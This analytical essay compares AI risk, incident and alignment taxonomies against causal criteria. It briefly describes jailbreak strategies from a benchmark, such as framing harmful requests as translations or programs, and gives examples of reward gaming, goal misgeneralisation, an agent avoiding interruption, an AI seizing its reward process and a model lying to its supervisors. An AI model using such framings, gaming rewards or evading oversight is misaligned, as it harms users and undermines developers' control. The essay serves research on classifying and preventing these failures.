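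Jiao and colleagues recorded the failure closest to the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The dataset counts this as a reliability failure. The team thinks this ordinary error became so serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but the dataset doesn't count that missing step. Someone choosing a remedy from the totals would try to improve the detector and might never think of adding a human check. The team avoids this mistake by describing its links between failures and harms as associations, not causes.

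### Separating known causes from suspected ones

Coders who have only news reports often have to guess at the cause, and a good form lets them record that it is a guess. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy does this for the AI Incident Database. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes its three linked lists, which cover what the system was for, what technology it used, and which technical failures led to the harm. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it, and explain their reasoning. Someone with better information can later upgrade or downgrade the label.

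In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were marked "potential". A system's purpose is nearly always known, so most of these labels probably concerned technology and causes. Without these markers, the database would have presented suspicions and established facts in the same way.

The method can make counts of the labels misleading. After identifying a system's purpose, coders look up earlier incidents with the same purpose and use their labels as hints. If an early coder guesses that a translation system failed because of biased data, the next coder with a translation case is more likely to guess the same. Ten such labels could then come from one guess. Analysts should therefore count "known" and "potential" causes separately.

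The taxonomy also leaves out harms that involve no technical failure, such as a deepfake that works as its maker intended. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points this out in a review of the database's first 750 or so incidents. The paper also discusses a second taxonomy, which classifies harms. The second taxonomy's developers repeatedly improved its definitions, examples and questions, which reduced but didn't eliminate variation between annotators, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. These differences matter most for intangible harms that depend on social norms.

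Coders can also disagree about what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A database could record this as one incident or as one per family, and its start and end are hard to date. Paeth and colleagues add that it may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Mandatory reporting would provide more facts, but companies sometimes don't have the relevant logs.

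### Does it cover new cases?

A taxonomy nearly always fits the cases its designer built it from, so a test of coverage needs new cases, ideally from a different kind of source. Bajaj, for instance, wrote a keyword program that reproduced 49 of the 50 labels in the dataset, but developed the keywords on those same 50 incidents and so doesn't claim that the program would work on others.

Popchanovska and colleagues ran such a test on a third MIT taxonomy, which classifies measures against AI risks. Its makers had derived it from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. Popchanovska's team compared it with 9,705 entries in three incident databases, about 6,900 of which mentioned a response to the incident. The team had to add four categories: restricting or withdrawing a product, legal action, financial remedies, and denial. Together with two smaller additions, these categories account for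 37% to 42% of the labels in each database, although some of the additions partly overlap with existing classes.

The frameworks recommend what companies ought to do, so they understandably omit responses such as denying everything. News reports cover such denials but seldom mention that engineers retrained a model. A designer who tests a taxonomy on only one kind of source will miss the responses that source leaves out.

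The team then tried the expanded taxonomy on 50 articles it hadn't used during development, and the categories were sufficient. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the team found the articles with keywords and several of the incidents were already in the databases. A random sample of incidents from the following year would be a harder test.

When a case doesn't fit the taxonomy, the form should show why. Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign a category of individual harm to 112 incidents (8.4%) because the reports contained too little information. Adding a class wouldn't solve that problem. The form therefore needs separate boxes for "not stated" and "no class fits", and only the second is a reason to revise the taxonomy.

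A class with few or no recorded incidents may still belong in a taxonomy. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language models with a ranking based on incidents. The incident data could measure only 17 of the 20 risks. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation 13th, but in the incident ranking they came 12th and second. Agreement between the rankings, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises near misses less, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so it may be no better than chance. The experts may be wrong, or prompt injections may rarely become public. Deleting every class with few incidents would assume that the experts are wrong.

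### Do the classes predict which intervention works?

The third test is the one that matters most for causal analysis. Suppose 100 AI products have each leaked personal data once, and the developer can afford one remedy per product. It recreates every leak in a laboratory and tries both remedies on each, a filter against hidden instructions and retraining the model without personal data. It then sorts the results by two taxonomies:

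| Taxonomy | Class | Leaks | Filter prevents | Retraining prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mechanism | Followed hidden instructions | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| | Repeated training data | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| By harm | Exposed home addresses | 50 | 27 | 18 |
| | Exposed medical details | 50 | 27 | 18 |

Without any classes, the developer's best choice is to give every product the filter, which prevents 54 leaks. Classifying by mechanism lets the developer choose a different remedy for each class, which prevents 90. Classifying by harm leads the developer to choose the filter for both classes, which still prevents 54, so it does not improve the decision. Coders might have agreed perfectly on both taxonomies, so their agreement would not reveal this difference.

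The developer should choose the remedies using half of the products and count the prevented leaks in the other half. Otherwise, a taxonomy with many tiny classes would look good by luck. The developer should also try the remedies on products that never leaked, to avoid selecting on the outcome and to find out whether a remedy causes problems of its own.

None of the agreement studies above makes this comparison. Ranganathan and colleagues come closest, because they recorded how engineers responded to each class of failure. In 48% of incidents, engineers only monitored the system. The paper's summary pairs restarts with faulty computers, which are in the infrastructure class. But its counts show that most restarts were for failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the models, partly because these failures make up 60% of all incidents. The counts also can't show whether a different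 response would have worked better.

Their best evidence comes from one remedy, a set of ways to keep connections open during long requests. After the team introduced it, the share of one customer's requests that ended in a particular timeout error fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025. The team checked that no other fix overlapped, but it had no comparison group of customers without the change. Even if the remedy caused the whole drop, the result supports a class for dropped connections but not the broader class of engine failures, which also includes memory leaks that this remedy wouldn't fix.

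### Revising the classes without breaking the time series

Any of the three tests may show that the taxonomy needs to change, and so may new technology. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if the classes change every year, nobody can tell whether a kind of incident is becoming more common. They leave this as an open problem. The following rules would reduce the damage:

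1. **Keep the facts as well as the labels.** Coders can then apply next year's classes without finding the original reports again.
2. **Number each version and store the number with every label.** Give a class a new name if its meaning changes, so that nobody adds up two different things.
3. **Split classes within their parent.** If "biased data" becomes "wrong target label" and "missing groups", the two still add up to the old total and the old series can continue.
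4. **Revise on a schedule.** Between revisions, put cases that don't fit under a provisional tag. Before charting a new class, check older incidents for it, because a tag invented in 2026 will be missing from incidents in 2022 even if the cause was present.
5. **Code a random sample under both versions.** Suppose the old definition of "privacy" gave 140 incidents in 2025 and a new one gives 120 in 2026. In the sample, the old definition covers 50 cases and the new one 40. Dividing 120 by 40/50 gives about 150 incidents under the old definition, so the apparent fall was probably a small rise. The sample should include cases from both years, in case the mix has changed.
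6. **Fix what the series counts.** Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question of the form "Among these subjects with this exposure, how many of these events happened per year?" They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a single entry can cover thousands of conversations, and the estimated number of conversations went from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither increase shows that chatbots became more dangerous, because more people may have used them and journalists may have paid more attention.

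## How the main AI risk taxonomies measure up

The four causal checks allow us to compare schemes that have little else in common. The first three are whether each class defines its cause without the harm, covers one stage of the causal chain and calls for one change. The fourth applies to the evidence that comes with a scheme rather than to its definitions, and is whether that evidence includes cases in which the cause was present and nothing went wrong. A scheme can fail all four and still suit people who only want to find risks or count harms.

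### Lists for finding and counting

AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, has a taxonomy made up only of harms. Abercrombie and colleagues, who published it in 2024, wanted categories that the general public could understand, such as physical, psychological and financial harm. Leaving out causes isn't a fault here, since the taxonomy doesn't aim to cover them and the people who report a harm often can't know its cause. Because the categories cover only one stage of the causal chain, a developer can't use them to decide which safeguard to build, but a database that records sources separately could use them as its list of harms.

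The MIT Domain Taxonomy is more ambitious and harder to classify. Slattery and colleagues write in their summary that it classifies risks by their effects, but they later describe it, more accurately, as a catalogue of "hazards and harms". For example, four of the six subdomains in "Socioeconomic & environmental harm" are harms: concentrated power, inequality, the devaluation of human work and environmental damage. The other two, competitive dynamics and governance failure, are causes.

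Some subdomains also cover more than one stage. "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" includes both a weakness and the event that exploits it, so a company that has the weakness but has never been attacked belongs in the same class as one that has lost its customers' data. The definition of "Governance failure" raises a different problem because it begins with "inadequate" rules and oversight, and people tend to call rules inadequate after something has gone wrong. "No law requires testing before release" would describe one such gap whether or not harm has occurred.

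Much of this would be easy to fix by moving competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency into a separate list of sources, which would keep all 24 entries. But that list would probably be incomplete, because the team excluded documents that focused on sources of risk instead of classifying risks. The repository is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers know about causes. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out how likely or severe each risk is and how risks affect one another. They recommend using the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and a structure for audits, but the scheme is better suited to design reviews.

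Governments have their own shared reference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort eight risks into three categories, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
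| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; loss of human autonomy |

One case can fit all three categories because "malicious use" is defined by what somebody intended, "malfunctions" by whether the system worked properly, and "systemic risks" by how widely the effects spread through society.

Listing influence and manipulation under malicious use can mislead, because the chapter also covers sycophancy and chatbots that make people dependent because their developers designed them to hold users' attention. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, there was no malicious user to stop. Bengio and colleagues say that some of these harms are unintended, and they return to dependence in the chapter on human autonomy. But a civil servant who worked from the list of contents would look for a malicious user behind these harms too.

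The entry for fake content fails the check on interventions because it groups harms that need different remedies. In one study cited in the chapter, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised as fake from 10.7% to 21.6%. Better labels might protect someone from a cloned voice asking for money, but they don't help a child whose classmates share a fake nude image of them, because the image does damage even if everyone knows it is fake. Removing sexual content from the data used to train image generators is a more promising remedy for that harm, but it wouldn't stop the voice scam.

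The evidence on harmless cases is mixed. Bengio and colleagues note that most of what people know about harm from fake content comes from incident databases. They also cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said somebody had made fake intimate images of them. A survey like this includes people who weren't harmed, so it can show how common the harm is, but not what caused it.

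The 2026 report drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Their absence doesn't mean they have become less serious.

### Misuse, accident and structure

The division between malicious use and malfunction is old, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the main objection to it in a 2019 Lawfare article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that if every harm must be either misuse or an accident, people look only at the last step before it, which is either someone misusing the system or the system malfunctioning. Policymakers then focus on that step too, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. They give less attention to the conditions that made the harm likely, although changing those conditions might achieve more.

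They use an avalanche as a comparison. A hiker or a small tremor may set it off, but if the slope is steep enough, something else would have done so sooner or later. One of their concerns is nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it easier to find another country's hidden missiles, that country may fear losing them in a first strike and prepare to launch sooner. This raises the risk of war even though nobody has misused the technology and nothing has malfunctioned.

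The argument fits the interventionist account of causes. Suppose two companies are racing to release similar models, and either model would enable the same wave of fraud. If either company holds back, the other releases anyway. An investigator who asks of each company whether the fraud would have happened without that company's release will answer yes both times, and may conclude that neither company's decision mattered. The answer changes only if the investigator considers changing both decisions at once, for instance through a rule that binds both companies.

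Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a further way of looking at risks, to complement the other two. Google DeepMind has since made it one of four areas. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper that Dafoe co-wrote, group risks by what drives them:

| Area | What drives the risk | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors through security, vetted access and monitoring |
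| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | Supervise training better, and guard against the model as if it were an untrusted employee |
| Mistakes | The world is complex, and the AI doesn't realise it is causing harm | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and other conditions that no single person or system controls | New norms or institutions, often different for each risk |

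Shah and colleagues wanted groups of pathways that similar measures could interrupt, which is unusually close to what causal analysis needs. They therefore grouped pathways by which actor, if any, has bad intentions. They avoided grouping by topics such as cyberattacks because two attacks on the same power station call for different defences if one comes from a hacker using an obedient model and the other from a model acting against its developer.

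They also warn that the areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, and the developer would need measures against both misalignment and misuse. This is a sensible position for a developer. The overlap would cause trouble only if somebody used the four areas as mutually exclusive values in an incident database.

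The definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes are weaker than the idea behind them because they all require an AI system to cause harm. Taken literally, the definition of misalignment excludes a model that lies to its supervisors but is caught before it causes harm, though this is exactly the kind of case a developer should study. The company does better in practice, because it gathers evidence about systems that haven't harmed anyone. It tests models for dangerous capabilities before release and has its own staff try to misuse them.

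Misalignment and mistakes can also look the same from outside. A wrong answer about a drug dose is misalignment if the model knew it was wrong, and otherwise a mistake. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. This widens the category of misalignment, but an investigator with only the transcript still has to guess whether the model knew.

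Structural risks are harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This definition captures the lesson of the two racing companies, and a coder could apply it case by case. But it specifies only which changes wouldn't have prevented the harm. An arms race and a stock market crash both qualify, and no single change would prevent both. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the responses as often "bespoke", and they leave structural risks out of the paper's scope.

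Even where an area suggests a common remedy, that remedy may make another area worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to a terrorist. They think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle, and recommend adding good governance and AI control, which limits the damage a model can do whatever its aims. They discuss future systems and don't measure the trade-off, but their argument is a reason to record a safeguard's effect on every class, not only the one it was meant for.

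Critch and Russell gave a different answer to the problem of structure in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms on the scale of whole societies. They classify by accountability, asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were acting as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The questions lead to six types:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** many people built or used the technology, and none is mainly accountable for the harm.
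- **Bigger than expected:** the makers didn't expect a large effect on society at all.
- **Worse than expected:** they expected a large effect, but a good one.
- **Wilful indifference:** they knew about the harm and accepted it as a side effect.
- **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals used the technology to do harm.
- **State weaponisation:** a state did so.

The first type describes structural harm directly, whereas DeepMind defines it only by exclusion. The scheme also suits regulators, who have to decide whom to hold responsible. It is less useful for choosing safeguards, since two harms that both turned out "worse than expected" may have nothing else in common. The second and third types also depend on how the effects compare with what the makers expected, so nobody can assign a case to them until the effects are known. A regulator could instead look in advance for a cause such as "released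 without an estimate of its effects on society".

### Lists that keep sources apart

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks separately from their sources. Companies must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The sources include what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow, such as the tools it can use.

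The Code also requires companies to connect the two lists through risk modelling, which it defines as a process aimed at "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk" might arise (quoted in Hoffmann's 2025 CSET study, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). A company has to explain, for example, how a model's skill at finding software flaws could cause a blackout.

The four risks are defined less consistently than the sources. Loss of control is an event, cyber offence is something people do, and manipulation counts only if it is harmful. This inconsistency matters less here than it would in a database, because the sources and pathways supply the causal detail. The Code's limited coverage is a bigger problem. It binds only companies that sign it, and it concerns the most powerful general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a hospital's simple scoring tool.

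In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) also separated risks from their sources, using the research literature. Their search found 1,781 documents. They kept 86, from which they identified 13 kinds of systemic risk and 50 sources. They also applied the distinction to a passage of the EU AI Act that mixes the two. For example, the Act refers to "risks" from models that copy themselves, but they classified self-replication as a source because the existence of a copy does not in itself harm anyone.

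Two problems remain. First, some items appear as both risks and sources. One of the 13 risks is "Governance", described as the difficulty of regulating something that changes so fast, and one of the 50 sources is "Rapid development outpacing regulation". These are the same thing, so one can't cause the other. Second, the paper doesn't say which sources contribute to which risks, out of 650 possible pairs. A regulator who wants to reduce one of the risks has to work out alone which of the 50 sources to tackle.

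Uuk and colleagues present their taxonomy as a first version, based on a rapid review, and call it "purely descriptive". They don't judge whether any of the risks is plausible. The taxonomy is valuable as a list of candidate sources, particularly for slow harms that never make the news as a single incident. Uuk and colleagues believe such harms are typical of systemic risk.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has the best-linked scheme of this kind, but it covers a narrower subject, the risks that arise when AI agents interact. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' goals and by what people wanted from the agents. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents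 cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs keep petrol expensive.

Separately from the failure modes, they list seven risk factors, such as agents lacking each other's information, networks that spread errors, and feedback loops. One factor can lead to several failure modes, and they mark which modes and factors apply to each of 13 case studies. Five of the 13 have factors but no failure mode. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, for instance, is marked only for network effects and destabilising dynamics. This is because the failure modes depend on what the agents were trying to achieve, and some disasters arise from weaknesses that have little to do with the agents' goals. A scheme that required a failure mode for every case would have hidden those weaknesses' role.

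In one of the case studies, Hammond and colleagues changed a suspected cause experimentally. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two of 40. But the two groups differed in both training and whether their rules conflicted, so two models trained on the same country's rules would have made a better control group. Still, the study records the runs in which the ambulance got through, which an incident database cannot do.

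The factors are of more than one kind. "Multi-agent security" is the name of a field, and it includes both agents that are easy to attack and the attacks themselves. Splitting these into separate factors would bring the scheme close to passing the first two checks.

### Six mechanisms from real incidents

Hoffmann worked in the opposite direction, from cases to classes. CSET had already annotated more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, and Hoffmann looked in them for recurring ways in which the use of AI led to harm. There are six:

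| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| **Harm by design:** the developer built the system to do harm | **AI failure:** the system made an error, broke down or was biased |
| **Misuse:** a user turned it to harm against the developer's wishes | **Failure of human oversight:** the people supervising it didn't catch the problem |
| **Attack:** somebody hacked or tricked the system | **Integration harm:** the system worked, but in a setting it didn't suit |

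The last of these is the scheme's most useful addition, because no category in the International AI Safety Report covers it as directly. For example, Chicago's police installed a system that detects the sound of gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, roughly doubling the number, and officers then took longer to reach 911 callers. Such delays could harm callers even if the system worked correctly and nobody misused it.

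As causal classes, the six have the same weakness as DeepMind's areas, since each is defined as a kind of harm. The weakness is worst for integration harm, which covers any harm that the other five don't explain after it has occurred, so a company can't check for it beforehand. A company can often check for a more specific cause. For example, Starbucks used a program that scheduled staff to match the expected number of customers, and employees got irregular hours at short notice. A manager could have noticed before the first rota that the program's objective didn't take predictable hours into account.

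The class for human oversight also mixes problems with different remedies. Three of Hoffmann's examples make this clear:

- Software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for British visas as suspicious, and the human reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid. Somebody should have looked at the overall figures.
- American doctors followed a program's risk scores for opioid misuse because they feared losing their licences. They needed legal protection more than a reminder to think for themselves.
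- Some cars returned control to the driver less than a second before a crash. The remedy is an earlier warning.

Hoffmann acknowledges these differences and writes that no single approach will prevent all harm. The six classes match broad types of response fairly well. For example, bans suit some systems built to do harm, and impact assessments suit integration harm. That may be enough detail for a policymaker, but an engineer will have to subdivide the classes.

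Hoffmann then tested the classes on a random sample of 200 incidents, which few designers of AI taxonomies do. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In 48, it was unclear from the reports whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, and the chart shows these separately. The finding that most incidents were unintentional needs more careful interpretation, because Hoffmann counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which raises that count.

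### Does harm depend on capability?

Hoffmann's most quoted conclusion will probably be that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". If true, it would count against laws that single out models trained with the most computing power. Hoffmann's evidence is that many of the incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. But Hoffmann doesn't calculate a correlation, and the incidents alone aren't enough to calculate one.

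Suppose 150 of 200 incidents involved single-purpose systems and 50 involved powerful general ones. If 30,000 single-purpose systems and 1,000 general ones were in use, the rates would be 0.5% and 5%, so a general system would be ten times as likely to be involved in an incident. If there were only 3,000 single-purpose systems, both rates would be 5%. The rates would change again if analysts counted uses instead of systems, because a popular chatbot may be used more often in a day than a court's scoring tool is in its lifetime. None of these rates accounts for the severity of the harm.

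Comparisons that include harmless cases suggest that capability matters for at least some mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues report a study which found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made the model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. Persuasion can be honest, so this doesn't measure harm, but a scammer would also benefit from a more persuasive model.

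Examples are enough to prove a more modest version of Hoffmann's claim, that weak systems can do serious damage. A program far from the frontier of AI allocated home care to disabled people in Arkansas and made errors affecting more than 19% of them. A law limited to the most capable models would not have covered it. The incidents can't support Hoffmann's further claim that a system's setting and governance determine its risk more strongly than its capability does. That claim may well be right, but Hoffmann doesn't test it.

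### A benchmark that calls itself causal

Developers also use taxonomies to decide what to test for. In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for Korean users. They criticise an earlier benchmark for sorting dangerous requests by topic, and describe their own taxonomy, taken from previous work, as "causality-oriented" because it focuses on how harm arises.

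The definitions don't support this. The taxonomy has 11 categories, including violence, privacy, copyright and weapons, and every definition begins with the word "content". The level above is more promising because it separates content that harms people who see it from content that does harm through the way people use it, which is a real difference in mechanism. But the third group consists of legal violations and includes weapons. A recipe for nerve gas is dangerous because somebody may follow it, whether or not a law forbids it, so by the scheme's own logic it belongs in the second group.

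Kim and colleagues also say that the new structure removes overlaps, but a request for help stealing someone's identity fits both "Privacy" and "Illegal or Unethical", and the two definitions provide no rule for choosing between them.

The experiments come closer to causal analysis than the taxonomy does. The researchers took requests that stated their harmful purpose openly and rewrote them with ten jailbreaking strategies, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. One of the models, Gemma 27B, gave harmful answers to 13.4% of the plain requests. Rewriting them as translation tasks raised this to 31.0%, and presenting them as programs to run raised it to 74.2%. Because the researchers changed a feature of the request and counted the safe answers as well as the harmful ones, the ten strategies would make better causal classes than the 11 topics. Learning that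 a model often gives harmful answers to requests presented as programs gives a developer a more specific problem to fix than learning that it is weak on "privacy".

The results are also relevant to the argument about capability. In three families of models, the larger version gave harmful answers more often than the smaller one, by between 0.3 and 5.5 percentage points. But on the questions specific to Korea, the rates for different models ranged from 10.4% to 48.6%, a much wider gap than the one between larger and smaller versions in any family. This could be because developers' safeguards matter more than size, although the models differ in other ways too.

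### The schemes side by side

In the table, "partly" means that some classes pass and others don't, or that the evidence covers only some of them.

| Scheme | Cause defined without the harm | One stage per class | One change per class | Harmless cases recorded | Whom it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC's harms | Doesn't aim at causes | Yes | No | No | The public, and anyone counting harms |
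| MIT domains (Slattery and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | No | Teams that need a checklist |
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Policymakers who need an overview |
| DeepMind's four areas (Shah and colleagues) | No, but easy to reword | Partly | Partly | Partly | Developers choosing safeguards |
| Critch and Russell's six types | Partly | Partly | No | No | Regulators deciding who is responsible |
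| EU code of practice | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Regulators and risk modellers |
| Systemic risks and sources (Uuk and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | No | No | Regulators collecting possible sources |
| Multi-agent risks (Hammond and colleagues) | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Alignment researchers |
| CSET's six mechanisms (Hoffmann) | No | Partly | Partly | No | Policymakers and incident investigators |
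| KSAFE-MM's topics (Kim and colleagues) | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes | Developers testing a model's answers |

No scheme passes all four checks. Including the faceted schemes of Gipiškis, Golpayegani and their colleagues would improve the second column of verdicts, but those schemes have gaps of their own. Risk modellers are the worst-served users because they need both harmless cases and clean classes, and the only scheme here that records harmless cases throughout sorts them by topic.

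An auditor or developer can describe more of an incident by combining schemes than by choosing one. When the agent leaks a customer's data after reading a malicious web page, the EU code's list of sources covers the tools the agent could use, Hoffmann's "attack" covers the event, and AIAAIC's list covers the harm. They would still have to record the mechanism themselves, because none of the three schemes captures it in enough detail to show whether a filter would have stopped the leak.

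Such combinations are probably rare because people who study harms and people who study sources tend to work apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics has concentrated on injustice and harms that people already suffer, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. They used a language model to rate the papers and found that 95.4% didn't engage in substance with the other field or with the tensions between the two.

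## How alignment taxonomies measure up

Alignment researchers' taxonomies cover a narrower subject than the general ones. They classify the ways an AI system can come to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers usually mean these classes to be causes, so the four causal checks are a fair test of them.

### Outer and inner misalignment

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* distinguishes the task a designer wants a system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies to teach it that task, and what the system does. **Outer misalignment** is a gap between the intended task and the specified objective. **Inner misalignment**, a concept Hubinger and colleagues popularised in 2019, is a gap between the specified objective and the goal the system learned from it.

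The standard example of an outer problem is **specification gaming**, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not the objective's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

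An inner problem can arise even if the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot always visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points. This is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent's skills still work in a new situation but it uses them for the wrong goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of ability.

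Neither definition mentions harm, so both classes largely pass the first check. They do worse on the second because both describe misbehaviour, which merges a source with the event it leads to. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker learning algorithm might never find the loophole in a flawed reward. The reward would still be flawed, but the developer would have no gaming to record. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a study in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was wrong. A developer who records only the gaming might therefore blame a new model for a flaw that was already in the reward.

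"Fix the specification" can also mean several different changes. A boat-racing agent went round in circles because its designers gave points for targets along the course. Removing those points would help with the boat, but not with a robot hand that fooled its rater by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, or a simulated robot that slid along the ground instead of walking because of a bug in the simulator.

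The evidence about remedies is better for goal misgeneralisation. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. When tested in games of 200 steps, it still favoured shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained in games of 200. Changing the length of the training games changed the agents' behaviour, so length was a cause in the interventionist sense. The experiment also includes runs that went well, whereas Krakovna and colleagues' collection of about 60 examples of specification gaming contains only cases that went wrong.

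### When one failure fits both classes

Shah and colleagues classify the shield collecting as misgeneralisation because the points were awarded correctly, and shields never earned any. But Krakovna and colleagues define a task's specification broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. By that definition, training on games of 25 steps was a bad specification, and the agent gamed it. Four researchers co-wrote both publications, so the difference doesn't come from rival schools of thought.

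The classification also depends on what the developer intended. Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot on conversations with doctors, who rate correct answers highly. The doctors happen to be right in every conversation, so the chatbot learns to agree with whoever is talking. When the company releases it to the public, it agrees with people who are wrong about their medicines.

| Intended objective | Specified objective | Class |
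|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The doctors' rule, which was to reward correct answers | Inner: the chatbot learned something other than the rule |
| Correct answers | The ratings they actually gave, which fit "agree with the user" equally well | Outer: the ratings didn't capture the intention |
| Agreement with doctors | The same ratings | Neither: the company gave the chatbot to the wrong users |

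Coders could agree on everything that happened and still choose different rows. "No training conversations in which the user was wrong" would be a better entry, because an engineer can check for it before release. It also implies a single fix, adding such conversations, and nobody has to decide what the objective was.

Specialists also disagree about how to classify real examples. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a guide to scenarios in which AI causes an existential catastrophe, discusses a scenario by Cohen and colleagues in which an advanced AI takes control of the process that supplies its reward. DeepMind classified this as specification gaming, while the guide describes it as closer to goal misgeneralisation. The classification depends on whether the specified objective is the reward signal itself, in which case the AI is doing what its designers specified, or the good work that the signal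 was supposed to measure, in which case the AI has learned the wrong goal.

Lack of ability can be a third candidate. Language models that learn to predict text often produce falsehoods, and one of the researchers Hadshar interviewed thought it was a matter of judgement whether this is specification gaming or just a lack of ability.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided technical AI safety into three areas. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a conference workshop that adopted the scheme, explains them as follows:

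- **Specification** means defining the system's purpose.
- **Robustness** means designing the system to withstand disturbances, such as a change in its surroundings.
- **Assurance** means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation.

These categories are kinds of work, and they don't correspond to kinds of cause. For example, poor monitoring can let a chatbot's bad advice continue unnoticed, but it doesn't make the chatbot give that advice, so in a causal record it would usually be a failed safeguard.

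The areas in the workshop's list of topics do not match causes well. The list puts "interruptibility" under assurance, but its example, an agent that learns to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward, is a specification problem. Fairness comes under specification and covers both historical prejudice in the data and poor sampling. As with "biased data", these need different remedies.

### Technical causes and paths to catastrophe

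*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, comes closest to having two causal facets. The team reviewed published threat models (accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe) and sorted them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The technical causes are specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or a combination of the two. In the main paths, either an AI seeks power for its own ends or many AI systems interact in harmful ways.

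Separating cause from path is useful because one cause can lead to catastrophe by either path, and a safeguard may block only one. For example, limiting what a single AI can control might do little about thousands of ordinary systems that each pursue a slightly wrong target. The scheme also allows for combined causes, and the threat model that the DeepMind team found most plausible includes both causes.

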